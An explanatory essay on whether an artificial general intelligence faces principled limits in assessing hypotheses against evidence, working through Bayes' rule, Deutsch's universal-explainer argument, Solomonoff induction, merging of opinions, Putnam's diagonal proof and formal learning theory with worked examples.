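# Is there any limit in principle to how well an artificial general intelligence could assess hypotheses against evidence?

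## What is being claimed, and what would count as a limit?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Some of that work is judging claims about the world, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure, whether a painting is a forgery, or whether speed cameras made a road safer. A common position in discussions of AI is that nothing in principle limits how well an AGI could judge such claims. On this view, an AGI could use statistics, the scientific method and the world's accumulated knowledge to take the critical assessment of a hypothesis to any level.

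Writers make this claim at very different strengths, and nobody has proved it as a theorem. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, makes a mild version of it, forecasting that AI will eventually automate the work of producing and communicating knowledge. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a forum post in the tradition of the philosopher Karl Popper, goes much further. It describes the human method of creating knowledge as universal, with "no limits to the problems it applies to", and infers that anything able to create some knowledge can create knowledge of every kind. The essay *The Structure of Opacity* (2025) rejects the idea that a powerful enough mind could answer any question put to it, calling this a "common fantasy". These writers mostly don't contradict one another, because they have different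 claims in mind.

### The terms

A hypothesis is a statement about the world that could be true or false and that evidence might bear on. "Eating less salt lowers blood pressure" is a hypothesis, but "People should eat less salt" is not, at least until someone says what goal the advice serves. Evidence means the observations, measurements and records that bear on a hypothesis, and the available evidence is the part an assessor can obtain.

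Definitions of AGI vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system that performs roughly as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a wording that *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises for leaving out physical tasks.

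The choice of definition matters because the median person cannot referee a clinical trial, so a system at exactly that level would not get far with hypotheses in medicine. The claim makes sense only for a system that can also do what statisticians, detectives and laboratory scientists do, and from here on "artificial general intelligence" means such a system. The words "to any level" also allow for the system to become much faster and more skilled than its first version, with much more memory. Genewein and colleagues use a separate term, artificial superintelligence, for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. The complaint about physical tasks also has some force, because many hypotheses cannot be tested until somebody goes out and takes a measurement.

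Critical assessment means working out how far the available evidence supports a hypothesis, which includes checking the data, the reasoning and the rival explanations. Being critical is as much an attitude as a technique. *Cargo Cult AI*, an article on whether scientific thinking is the essence of intelligence, describes such thinking as an honest effort to invalidate a hypothesis before drawing conclusions from it.

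To assess the hypothesis that a town's new speed cameras reduced crashes, an assessor first derives predictions from it: crashes should fall at the camera sites, fall by more than they do elsewhere, and start falling around the date of installation. The assessor then examines the data and the design of the study. The police may have changed how they record minor collisions that year. The council may have put the cameras where the previous year had been unusually bad, in which case crashes would probably have dropped anyway. The assessor also needs to check the statistics, since chance alone quite often produces a change like a fall from 14 crashes to 9. The remaining steps are to look for rival explanations, such as a new bypass or a rise in petrol prices, and to consider how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with, given what cameras have done in other towns.

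An assessment can produce a verdict (the cameras worked), a probability (there is about a 70% chance that they worked), or a finding that the evidence does not settle the question. An assessor who correctly reports the third has done the job. People easily forget this, though much of the argument over limits depends on it.

Searching for rival hypotheses is the least mechanical part of assessment. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) treats conjecture and criticism as what drives general intelligence, because a system that only compares the hypotheses it already has cannot fix errors that come from lacking the right one. To fix them, it must be able to notice that its list is inadequate and extend it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, if the evidence makes a hypothesis very improbable compared with its listed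 rivals, the hypothesis is very improbable overall, because adding rivals can only lower its probability further. But a hypothesis is not close to certain just because the evidence nearly eliminates every listed rival, since someone may still think of a better explanation.

### How evidence changes a probability

The usual mathematical account of the weighing step is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance for and nine against.

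Suppose a damp patch appears on a bedroom ceiling, and the only explanations in play are a leaking roof and a leaking pipe. In houses of this kind, suppose further, the roof is the cause one time in ten. That 10% is the prior, the probability given to the hypothesis before taking a new piece of evidence into account. The owner then notices that the patch spread after a storm. Say 80% of roof leaks do that, while only 20% of pipe leaks happen to. The observation is therefore four times as probable if the roof is leaking as it is if a pipe is. This number, 4, is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

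posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 9) × 4 = 4 to 9

Odds of 4 to 9 equal a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patches, 100 come from roofs, and 80 of those spread after a storm. The other 900 come from pipes, and 180 of those spread. So roof leaks cause 80 of the 260 spreading patches, or about 31%. The clue roughly triples the probability of a roof leak, from 10%, but a pipe leak is still more likely.

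A second clue with the same ratio, say a slipped tile, would take the odds to 16 to 9, or 64%. Multiplying again is valid only if, whichever explanation is true, one clue does not make the other more or less probable. For example, two neighbours' mentions of the same storm should not be counted as two separate clues.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. White paint on the ceiling is as probable with a leaking pipe as with a leaking roof, so the odds stay at 1 to 9, and a thousand more such facts would leave them there. The quantity of evidence matters much less than whether it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. This was also the issue in 2026, when writers disputed whether an ideal reasoner could settle the risk from AI on present evidence.

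People can mistake strong evidence for conclusive evidence when a hypothesis has a low prior probability. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022), half a percent of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 99% of those who have it and 2% of those who do not. A positive result raises the odds of disease about fiftyfold, but only to roughly 1 to 4, a probability of about 20%.

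In medicine, priors often come from base rates, the frequency of each disorder in the group the patient belongs to. Elsewhere they rest on less exact considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among these the hypothesis's simplicity, whether it has been contrived to fit, and whether there is a reasonable causal mechanism behind it. Such judgements are often too vague to give a single figure, but this matters less when the evidence is stronger. If one assessor starts at 1% and another at 50%, a likelihood ratio of 4 takes them to about 4% and 80%, while a ratio of 10,000 takes both to 99% or higher.

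Probability theorists have long disagreed about what a prior measures. Some, including Keynes and Jeffreys, took it to measure how plausible a hypothesis is given stated background considerations. Others, following Ramsey and de Finetti, take it to express one person's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that, on this second view, claims about evidence always implicitly refer to somebody's beliefs. If so, the question of how far the evidence supports a hypothesis may not have one right answer for an AGI to find. The likelihood ratio is often less contentious, since people who disagree about priors can still agree on what each hypothesis predicts. In such cases, an AGI could report the ratio and the posterior that follows from each reasonable prior. Whether that is a full assessment depends partly on what the assessment is for.

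### Two distinctions about limits

A limit is practical if more time, computing power, money or skill would move it, and principled if no improvement in the assessor's skill, speed or memory could remove it. Some limits come from the assessor, and others from what the evidence can show.

| | Practical | Principled |
|---|---|---|
| On the assessor | An analyst has time to read 40 of the 4,000 relevant studies | No method can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop running |
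| On the evidence | Nobody has run the trial yet | The only record burned, and no other trace survives |

Only the right-hand column counts against a claim about what is possible in principle. Only the top row reflects the quality of the assessor. If an archive has burned and no copies survive, an excellent historian is as stuck as a lazy one.

Some limits are hard to classify as practical or fundamental. Finding out whether a treatment improves ten-year survival normally takes ten years of observing patients, however fast the investigator thinks, unless someone can simulate the relevant biology precisely enough. Genewein and colleagues include this dependence on real time among the fundamental limits on even a superintelligence, along with the speed of light, the finite precision of measurements and the limits of logic. Under the definition used here, it is a practical limit because waiting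 removes it, but the distinction makes no difference to a doctor who has to choose a treatment this year.

Their list comes with the caveat that knowing such limits exist does not make it easy to predict whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. Likewise, showing that no assessor could settle some questions does not show that a given question about salt or speed cameras is one of them.

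### Three readings of the claim

On the human-comparison reading, the claim is that an AGI could make any critical assessment that people can make. This is very nearly true by definition: if an AGI can do the full range of human intellectual work, and that work includes assessing hypotheses, the claim follows. Whether anyone can build such a system remains open. But *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed comparator, because people differ so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. "Any assessment that people can make" might mean what one person can assess in an afternoon or what the whole field of epidemiology can assess over fifty years. Matching people by either standard would not show that there is no limit, since people have limits too.

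The evidence reading is the stronger claim that an AGI could always work out how far the available evidence supports a hypothesis. This includes hypotheses that no human could assess because the evidence is too extensive or too complicated for any research community. But the AGI would only have to assess the evidence correctly, and a correct assessment can be that the evidence does not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

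On the truth reading, an AGI could find out whether any given hypothesis is true.

The three readings differ even in an everyday case. This morning a man alone in his kitchen tossed a coin, caught it, and put it back in his pocket without looking, and nobody recorded the result. Consider the hypothesis that the coin landed heads. People would give it a probability of about 50%, because coins are close to fair and there is no other relevant evidence. An AGI could do the same, so the human-comparison reading holds. The evidence reading also holds, because 50% is what the available evidence supports. The truth reading fails, because the coin did land one way or the other and no amount of intelligence will recover which.

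A cleverer assessor might find traces that people miss. Perhaps a phone on the counter picked up the sound of the catch, and perhaps heads and tails sound very slightly different. If so, the likelihood ratio was never exactly 1, and the evidence existed but nobody knew how to read it. People should therefore be slow to declare a question closed. Still, as *The Structure of Opacity* concedes, a superintelligence could infer more from traces than people can, but it could not recover information that the world no longer contains. Underdetermination, where rival hypotheses fit all the evidence, can cause the same problem even when every record survives.

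The difference between the readings also matters for much bigger questions than a coin toss. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives maybe a 60% chance that AIs could in principle find the correct answers to major moral questions. He also thinks it likely that AIs would get closer to the right answers than humans do even if they never reach them, which is consistent with his doubt about whether they could. (Whether moral claims are hypotheses in the sense used here depends on whether they can be true or false, which philosophers dispute.)

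In the truth reading, "find out" could mean settling on the right answer, or settling on it and knowing that it is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who examines ravens one after another to learn whether all of them are black. She answers yes after the first black raven and changes her answer to no only if she sees a raven of another colour. She therefore settles on an answer that is right about all the ravens she will ever observe. But while every raven so far has been black, she can't be certain that the next one will be too. An AGI following her method could settle on the truth about ravens without ever being able to tell that it had.

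## Why might there be no limit?

Four arguments support the claim that there is no limit. Two concern what brains and computers can do, and the other two are mathematical results about learning from data. They support different readings of the claim, but none supports the truth reading.

### The argument from computation

1. Every known way of criticising a hypothesis is something that people do and teach to one another, such as deriving predictions, checking the statistics or thinking up rival explanations.
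2. People do these things with their brains, helped by paper, instruments and colleagues.
3. A computer with enough memory and time could carry out any process that a brain carries out.
4. So some computer program could criticise hypotheses in every way that people know.
5. Engineers can give such a program more memory and working time than any person has.
6. So it could make every assessment that people can make, along with others that are too long for them.

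Most of the doubt is about step 3. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, support it by pointing out that every physical system we know of is computable, and a brain is a physical system. David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, also argues for it in an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *David Deutsch*. He imagines somebody born without whatever part of the brain supplies mathematical insight. That part would have affected the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust would do the same job. Deutsch concedes that nobody can prove a brain simulation possible before building one, or at least producing a design that provably works. Still, anyone who rejects step 3 would need to explain which part of the brain does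 something that no program could calculate.

Steps 1 to 4 are enough for the human-comparison reading. They show that a suitable program exists, though not that anyone knows how to write it.

The evidence reading needs two further premises. The first is that the methods people know, or new ones that an AGI could invent, are good enough to weigh any body of evidence. The second is that the weighing always finishes within the time and memory that somebody could supply. Step 5 doesn't establish the second premise, because being able to supply more time and memory doesn't mean being able to supply enough. Deutsch himself mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and says that many instances would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. The truth reading also requires the world to contain evidence that separates each true hypothesis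 from its false rivals, and no fact about computers could guarantee that.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch makes a more ambitious argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He is answering the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains in the way that quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. A forum thread, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes the main passages, from chapters 3 and 7. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

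1. If human brains are unable to grasp something, they lack either speed and memory or some different kind of ability.
2. People can make up for a lack of speed and memory with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
3. If no computer could make up for the lack, then part of the world would be inexplicable. Deutsch thinks that believing in such a realm is no better than believing in the myth of Persephone.
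4. So people can explain anything that can be explained, which makes them "universal explainers".
5. An AI that could really think would be a universal explainer too.

Deutsch offers step 5 as a guess. He writes that the abilities that make someone a person seem to have arrived in humans in a single jump, and that he knows of no plausible argument that anything could acquire them separately.

The argument applies to people as well as machines. Deutsch told Patel that humans and AGIs can explain the same range of things, so an AGI could explain nothing that people with good enough computers could not. If he is right, an AGI might be enormously faster than a human research community, but it would never reach a hypothesis that people could not in principle reach.

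One commenter in the thread objects that only a computer with infinite memory is universal, and neither brains nor AIs have that. The objection is that finite memory limits which concepts and theories a mind can hold, and not only how many. Another commenter replies that people can create more memory whenever they need it. This seems right as far as it goes. Nobody can write down all the whole numbers, but someone who could always get more paper could write down any particular one.

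Memory might run out, though. Patel raised the possibility that only a finite amount of matter will ever be within our reach, which would cap the total amount of computation. Deutsch answered that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, that he guessed there is no such cap, and that any cap would come from the universe and not from the design of our minds. The source of the cap matters for his theory of minds, but an assessor that has run out of memory can't continue, whatever the cause. A cap would probably limit our ability to calculate what theories predict long before it limited our ability to write them down. For example, the equations of general relativity fit on a postcard, but working out what happens when two black holes collide takes a supercomputer.

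Step 3 looks weaker than the reply about memory. People's habits of thought might never lead them to the right idea, even in a world that is entirely lawful and explicable to some minds, and this would involve nothing supernatural. A commenter in the thread says that people can't list what they are unable to think of, and can at best notice that they are confused. Deutsch would presumably say that habits of thought are software, which people can change. But somebody has to find the better software, and the argument doesn't show that anyone would.

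Patel pressed Deutsch on differences between people. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and it is hard to picture them inventing quantum computing. Deutsch attributed this to culture and motivation. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. When Patel asked what could falsify the theory, Deutsch said no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by arguing that each proposed limit on explanation is a bad explanation, and that anyone who calls something impossible should say why.

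That demand is reasonable, and Deutsch accepts limits that meet it, including the proven undecidability of some mathematical propositions. But the lack of a good argument for a limit is only modest evidence that there isn't one. Being able to explain how coins tumble also doesn't mean being able to find out how an unrecorded toss landed.

### Solomonoff induction

David Deutsch, quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, says that science is "not about extracting theories from data" but about guessing explanations and criticising them. The mathematical case for there being no limit starts from something much closer to the view he rejects, so a supporter cannot simply combine it with his case.

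It goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who published a general theory of learning from data in 1964. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting that weighs every computable explanation of the data, giving shorter ones more weight. It works like this:

1. Write the evidence as a string of 0s and 1s, for example with a 1 for each black raven and a 0 for each raven of another colour.
2. Choose a programming language and consider every program in it. Each program is itself a string of bits.
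3. Give each program a weight equal to the chance of producing it by tossing a coin once for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight.
4. Strike out the programs whose output contradicts the evidence so far.
5. Predict the next bit by a vote of the surviving programs, counting each according to its weight.
6. When the next bit arrives, return to step 4.

Suppose the evidence is 010101, a 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 15-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight of the longer one. If no other programs fit the evidence, the probability that the next bit is 0 would be 32/33, or about 97%. If the next bit were 1 instead, the shorter program would be ruled out and all later predictions would come from the longer one.

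The list contains every computable explanation, so it includes the right one if the source of the data is computable. In principle, this removes the worry that an assessor may never think of the true hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a new theory gets a weight based on its length, and the old evidence then counts for or against it in the normal way. A theory contrived to fit the data has to contain the data, which makes it long and therefore improbable.

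The weights also remove a difficulty with universal statements such as "all ravens are black". Many statisticians would start by treating every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that, on this assumption, if there are a million ravens and the first thousand are all black, the probability that the rest are black too is only about 0.1%. For an infinite population, the probability stays at zero however many black ravens appear. Solomonoff's method gives the universal statement a positive probability from the start, so evidence can raise it.

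Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his predictor's total error is limited. Take any computable source, meaning a process whose probabilities some program could calculate, such as a repeating pattern or a biased coin. At each step, compare the probability that the predictor gives to the next bit with the probability that somebody who knew the source would give. Square the difference, and add up the squares over the whole endless sequence. For binary data, Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, state the bound as:

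total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the source, and (ln 2)/2 is about 0.347. (Rathmanner and Hutter's bound is twice as large because it counts the errors on 0 and on 1 separately.) If K is 1,000 bits, roughly the information in 125 characters of plain text, the total squared error is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor could make about 35,000 such errors. Over the first million predictions, the average squared error would be no more than 0.00035, or a typical error of less than two percentage points.

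The bound holds because the program for the true source is on the list, with a weight of 2^−K. Whatever data arrive, the weighted vote must therefore have given them at least 2^−K times the probability that the true source gave them. Each bad prediction tends to lower this ratio, and since the ratio cannot fall below 2^−K, the total amount of bad prediction is limited. Hutter adds that errors in proportion to K are unavoidable for most sources, so no other method could do much better across all sources.

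The bound does not determine when the errors will occur. A source could print a million 1s and then switch to something complicated. Its shortest program has to describe the second part as well, so K is large from the beginning, but this cannot be inferred from the 1s alone. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, gives the example of a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, then makes large errors again when the questions suddenly switch to linguistics. He notes that we normally don't know K, so even after a long run of accurate predictions we cannot calculate how much more error the bound allows.

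Prediction is easier when the past is a fair sample of the future. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. The original bound allows a vast number of errors, but after seeing the whole picture once, the predictor has very little left to learn.

A predictor can have a small total error without being able to foresee events. Someone who knew that the source was a fair coin would assign heads a probability of 50% before each toss, and a predictor that does the same has no error by this measure. The result therefore supports something like the evidence reading for data from computable sources, but gives little support to the truth reading. Even the support for the evidence reading is qualified, because no computer can carry out the method exactly and the weights depend on the programming language chosen in step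 2.

Any real system could at best approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and even a good approximation can lose much of the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose average loss, measured in bits over the whole sequence, is within a small amount η of the ideal predictor's. Their total error stays finite for every computable source, but the approximation can add an amount proportional to η × 2^K. For a source with a K of 20 bits and an η of 0.01 bits, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 7, while the approximation could add about 10,000, up to a constant factor.

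Suppose we made the ideal predictor's forecasts worse, but only after one particular opening to which it assigns a very low probability. Its average accuracy would barely change, because that opening hardly ever comes up. But for a source that always begins that way, the worse forecasts would reduce accuracy every time.

The weighted average of the extra error across all sources is only about η. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare settings. The same pattern could make them bad at assessing new hypotheses, many of which concern things that have rarely or never come up before.

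### Merging of opinions

If a prior is only one person's degree of belief, two faultless reasoners could look at the same evidence and give different answers. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 shows that, under one condition, this kind of disagreement fades:

1. Two reasoners have different priors about how an endless stream of data will go.
2. Neither gives a probability of zero to anything that the other considers possible.
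3. Both see the same data, and both update by Bayes' rule.
4. Then, with probability 1 by either reasoner's lights, their predictions about the whole of the remaining future come together. The largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero.

In *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe the condition in step 2 as a requirement that the reasoners "agree on what events are possible". They must agree about infinite sequences of events as well as finite ones. Suppose one person is certain that a coin has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads on each toss, and another is certain that the chance is exactly 60%. Both think that any finite run of tosses could happen. But the first assigns zero probability to a long-run share of 60% heads, and the second assigns zero probability to any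 other share. Neither will ever change their estimate, however the coin lands.

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* covers an easier case. A sceptic starts out expecting a coin to land heads about 11% of the time and an optimist about 89%, but neither rules out any possible bias. The coin's true rate is 65%. After 600 simulated tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point.

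The two reasoners' views of the whole future take much longer to merge. After the same 600 tosses, they still differ by 23 percentage points on the probability that the long-run share of heads will be above about 64%. By QuantEcon's approximation, this gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one point would take around 340,000 tosses. The Blackwell and Dubins theorem gives no rate of merging. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't cover a coin with a single fixed bias, because both reasoners spread their belief over so many possible biases that each exact one has probability zero. QuantEcon uses a different theorem for that case.

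For some purposes, the condition is stricter than necessary. *Compatible Measures and Merging*, a 1996 paper, shows that in many cases where the condition fails, predictions about the near future can still converge at nearly all times.

Two people who both rule out the truth can come to agree on a mistake. But the theorem also applies when one of the two reasoners is replaced by the process that generates the data. An assessor that rules out nothing the process might do will then come to predict as well as somebody who knew the process. Solomonoff's predictor meets this requirement for every computable source, and Rathmanner and Hutter use the theorem to extend his result from the next bit to the entire future. In practice, an AGI should therefore avoid giving hypotheses a prior of zero, since continued data can correct any other poor choice of prior.

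The theorem concerns predictions, but people often want to know which hypothesis is true. Suppose the sceptic is 90% sure that the coin was minted on a Tuesday, the optimist is 10% sure, and the day of minting makes no difference to how a coin lands. Every toss then has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether the coin was minted on a Tuesday. After a billion tosses, the two will agree almost perfectly about the next billion, but they will still be 90% and 10% sure about the Tuesday. Records from the mint, if they exist, could settle the question. But if two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything anyone could ever observe, the theorem gives no reason to expect the reasoners to agree on which is true.

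## Can a single method assess every hypothesis?

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no computer program, even with unlimited time, memory and data, can learn to predict every pattern that computer programs can produce. His target was Rudolf Carnap's long effort to turn the weighing of evidence into a formal logic. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that Putnam thought such a method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam proved that no method can meet both requirements.

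### A pattern that each program misses

The proof is a recipe:

1. Take any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each possible next bit.
2. Run it on the empty string, and write down a bit to which it gives a probability of 50% or less.
3. Run it on everything written so far, and again add a bit to which it gives 50% or less.
4. Repeat step 3 forever.

On the resulting sequence, the program never does better than a coin toss. But the sequence is computable, because these steps compute it.

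A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being a 1 if k of the first n bits were 1s. Before any data, that probability is 50%, and the recipe writes 0 whenever there is a tie. The probability of a 1 then falls to one third, so the recipe writes 1, the less likely bit. That brings the probability back to 50%, and the recipe writes 0 again. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is therefore 010101 and so on, which is an easy pattern to predict.

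A programmer could patch the rule to look for alternating bits, but the patched rule is still a program, and it fails on some other sequence. A program that rewrites itself as it learns has the same weakness, because the program and all its future revisions are together one procedure for turning data into predictions.

An AGI could still combine many methods. Sterkenburg describes a result about pooled forecasts that holds for every sequence of data, whatever its source. It measures loss in bits. A forecast that gives a 50% probability to what happens has a loss of one bit, and one that gives it 25% has a loss of two. Suppose a pool starts with 1,000 programs of equal weight and shifts weight towards those that predict well. However long the sequence, the pool's total loss never exceeds that of its best member by more than about 10 bits. For a million programs, the figure is 20 bits.

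But no program can run a pool that contains every computable predictor. Putnam's recipe also works on the pool, producing a sequence on which the pool's loss is at least one bit per prediction. No member's loss can be more than 10 bits lower than the pool's, so none of the 1,000 does much better than guessing.

This counts against the truth reading, because for any program there is a true hypothesis about how some sequence continues, and the program's predictions will never come to reflect it. It also counts against the evidence reading if Solomonoff's ideal predictor is the standard of correct assessment. That predictor would become nearly certain of each next bit, while the program would keep giving the correct bit a probability of 50% or less.

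Putnam's theorem does not rule out a machine that assesses hypotheses as well as humans do. If a computer could carry out any process that a brain carries out, the theorem also applies to people and to whole scientific communities. To use it to show that human scientists can outdo every possible machine, one would first have to show that human thought is not computable.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, apply the same kind of argument to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They number the models and the questions, then define the true answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, and they conclude that a model that never hallucinates is mathematically impossible. That conclusion is too strong, because their "truths" depend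 on the models' answers and needn't correspond to anything anyone wants to know. They also count "I don't know" as a hallucination, though it is sometimes the correct assessment.

A better reason to doubt that these results matter much in practice is that nature rarely behaves like Putnam's recipe. To defeat an assessor at every step, a process has to do the opposite of what the assessor predicts, and what people know about physics and biology gives them good reason to expect that few processes do. A virus, for example, does not run an epidemiologist's software and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Competitors are the exception, because a trader with a copy of an AGI's forecasting program could follow the recipe deliberately. The AGI could protect itself by guessing at random, but then it would be right only half the time.

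### Why nobody can run Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it is not computable. If a program could compute its predictions, Putnam's recipe would produce a computable sequence on which the predictor kept failing, which would contradict the bound on its total error.

An assessor runs into difficulty when it has to rule out the programs that disagree with the data. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. No general method can tell these apart from programs that are merely slow, so the assessor can't always find out which programs it should still count.

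An assessor could approximate the right probabilities by running every program for longer and longer, adding each program's weight as its output arrives. Sterkenburg explains that the weight for any given string then only rises, towards its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such weights, which can rise or fall. The estimates eventually approach the right probability, but nobody can calculate how close they are at any stage. The assessor still has to stop somewhere to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary program, and it fails on some computable sequence.

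Supporters of the theory often treat it as a standard that real systems should approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable method counts as an approximation, given a suitable choice of programming language and time limit, so this advice rules out no computable method. He thinks developers would do better to examine the assumptions their methods unavoidably make. This seems right as a criticism of the theory's practical advice. The theory can still define ideal prediction, but no program can reach that ideal, so the definition does not show that an AGI could.

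In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, found that a computable predictor has to be complicated to perform well, even if it only has to learn *simple* sequences, meaning those that a short program can print. He allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counted it as successful if it eventually stopped making errors. For every predictor, there is a sequence it fails to learn whose program is only slightly longer than the predictor itself, because that program only has to run the predictor and print the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

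Such predictors exist, and they needn't be much longer than n bits. But the one Legg constructs has to contain the number of programs up to n bits long that go on printing forever. No program can work out that number for every n, and observing the sequence doesn't reveal it. He also proves that, above a certain value of n, a given consistent system of mathematics can't prove that any particular predictor is this strong. He puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices. An AGI could in principle have a very powerful method of prediction without being able to prove how powerful it was.

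Another of Legg's results is more encouraging. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. For the hundredth bit, that limit is about 10^30 steps. Only sequences that take an astronomical amount of computing to generate can therefore require a complicated predictor. If physical processes can't do that much computing, the short predictor could learn every computable sequence they produce, although it would itself need even more steps.

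Many scientific hypotheses are also harder to handle than predictions about the next bit, because stating them requires mathematics. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider an assessor that tries to give a probability to every statement in a language that includes arithmetic. On one well-known approach, every truth of arithmetic gets a probability of 1 and every falsehood 0. A program that could calculate those probabilities even roughly could tell the truths from the falsehoods. It could then work out whether any given program ever stops, which no program can do.

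Mercier and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement based on what the axioms of arithmetic can prove. The probabilities became easier to define, but they were still not computable. This is a problem for the evidence reading if a full assessment means a perfectly consistent probability for every hypothesis. An AGI could instead leave some statements without a probability or tolerate some inconsistency, as mathematicians do when they bet on an unproved conjecture.

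### Which questions could endless evidence settle?

Even an assessor that could do uncomputable things would face limits on what evidence can show. Formal learning theory, which studies when a method of inquiry is sure to reach the truth, describes these limits precisely. Its main definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, depend on what the inquirer already takes for granted:

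- A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, the observations will eventually prove it. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, because one white raven proves it.
- A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, the observations will eventually disprove it. "All ravens are black" is refutable for the same reason.
- A question is decidable in the limit if some method is sure to arrive at the right answer eventually and never change it again. The method need not reveal when it has got there.

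The central theorem is that a question is decidable in the limit exactly when each of its possible answers is a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses. Such a disjunction joins refutable hypotheses with "or", and there may be infinitely many of them as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Such lists are enough because a method can merge the lists for all the answers into one and always give the answer that contains the earliest hypothesis not yet refuted. Some hypothesis on the merged list is true, and the evidence will never refute it. The evidence will eventually refute every false hypothesis that comes before it, and from then on the method gives the right answer.

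Suppose an ornithologist will see an endless series of swans, each black or white. She knows that either all but finitely many are white or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of birds can refute either hypothesis. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions. If she kept her hypothesis until the evidence contradicted it, she could hold a false one forever, dismissing every swan that didn't fit as another exception.

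The question is still decidable in the limit. "All but finitely many are white" means that there are no black swans, or at most one, or at most two, and so on. Each of these hypotheses is refutable, and "all but finitely many are black" can be divided in the same way. She merges the two lists in the order "no black, no white, at most one black, at most one white", and so on, and bases her answer on the earliest hypothesis not yet refuted. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, that hypothesis is "at most 50 black", so she answers that all but finitely many are white. If every later swan is black, she changes her answer at the 101st black swan and never changes it again.

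Now change the question slightly. She no longer knows that one colour eventually takes over, and she wants to know whether finitely many or infinitely many swans are black. Here an adversary who chooses the colour of each swan can defeat any method:

1. Show white swans until the method answers "finitely many". It must do so at some point, because if white swans continued forever, that would be the right answer.
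2. Then show black swans until the method answers "infinitely many". It must do this too, because if black swans continued forever, "finitely many" would be wrong.
3. Return to step 1.

Each round adds at least one black swan, so infinitely many swans are black, but the method keeps changing its answer and never settles on this. The theorem therefore implies that "infinitely many swans are black" is not a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses, although "finitely many swans are black" is.

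Unlimited intelligence would not help, because the argument applies to every possible method, computable or not. The truth reading therefore fails here even in its weaker sense, which requires an assessor only to settle on the right answer, not to know that it is right. The argument does not affect the evidence reading, since an assessor can correctly report that both answers remain possible however many swans it has observed.

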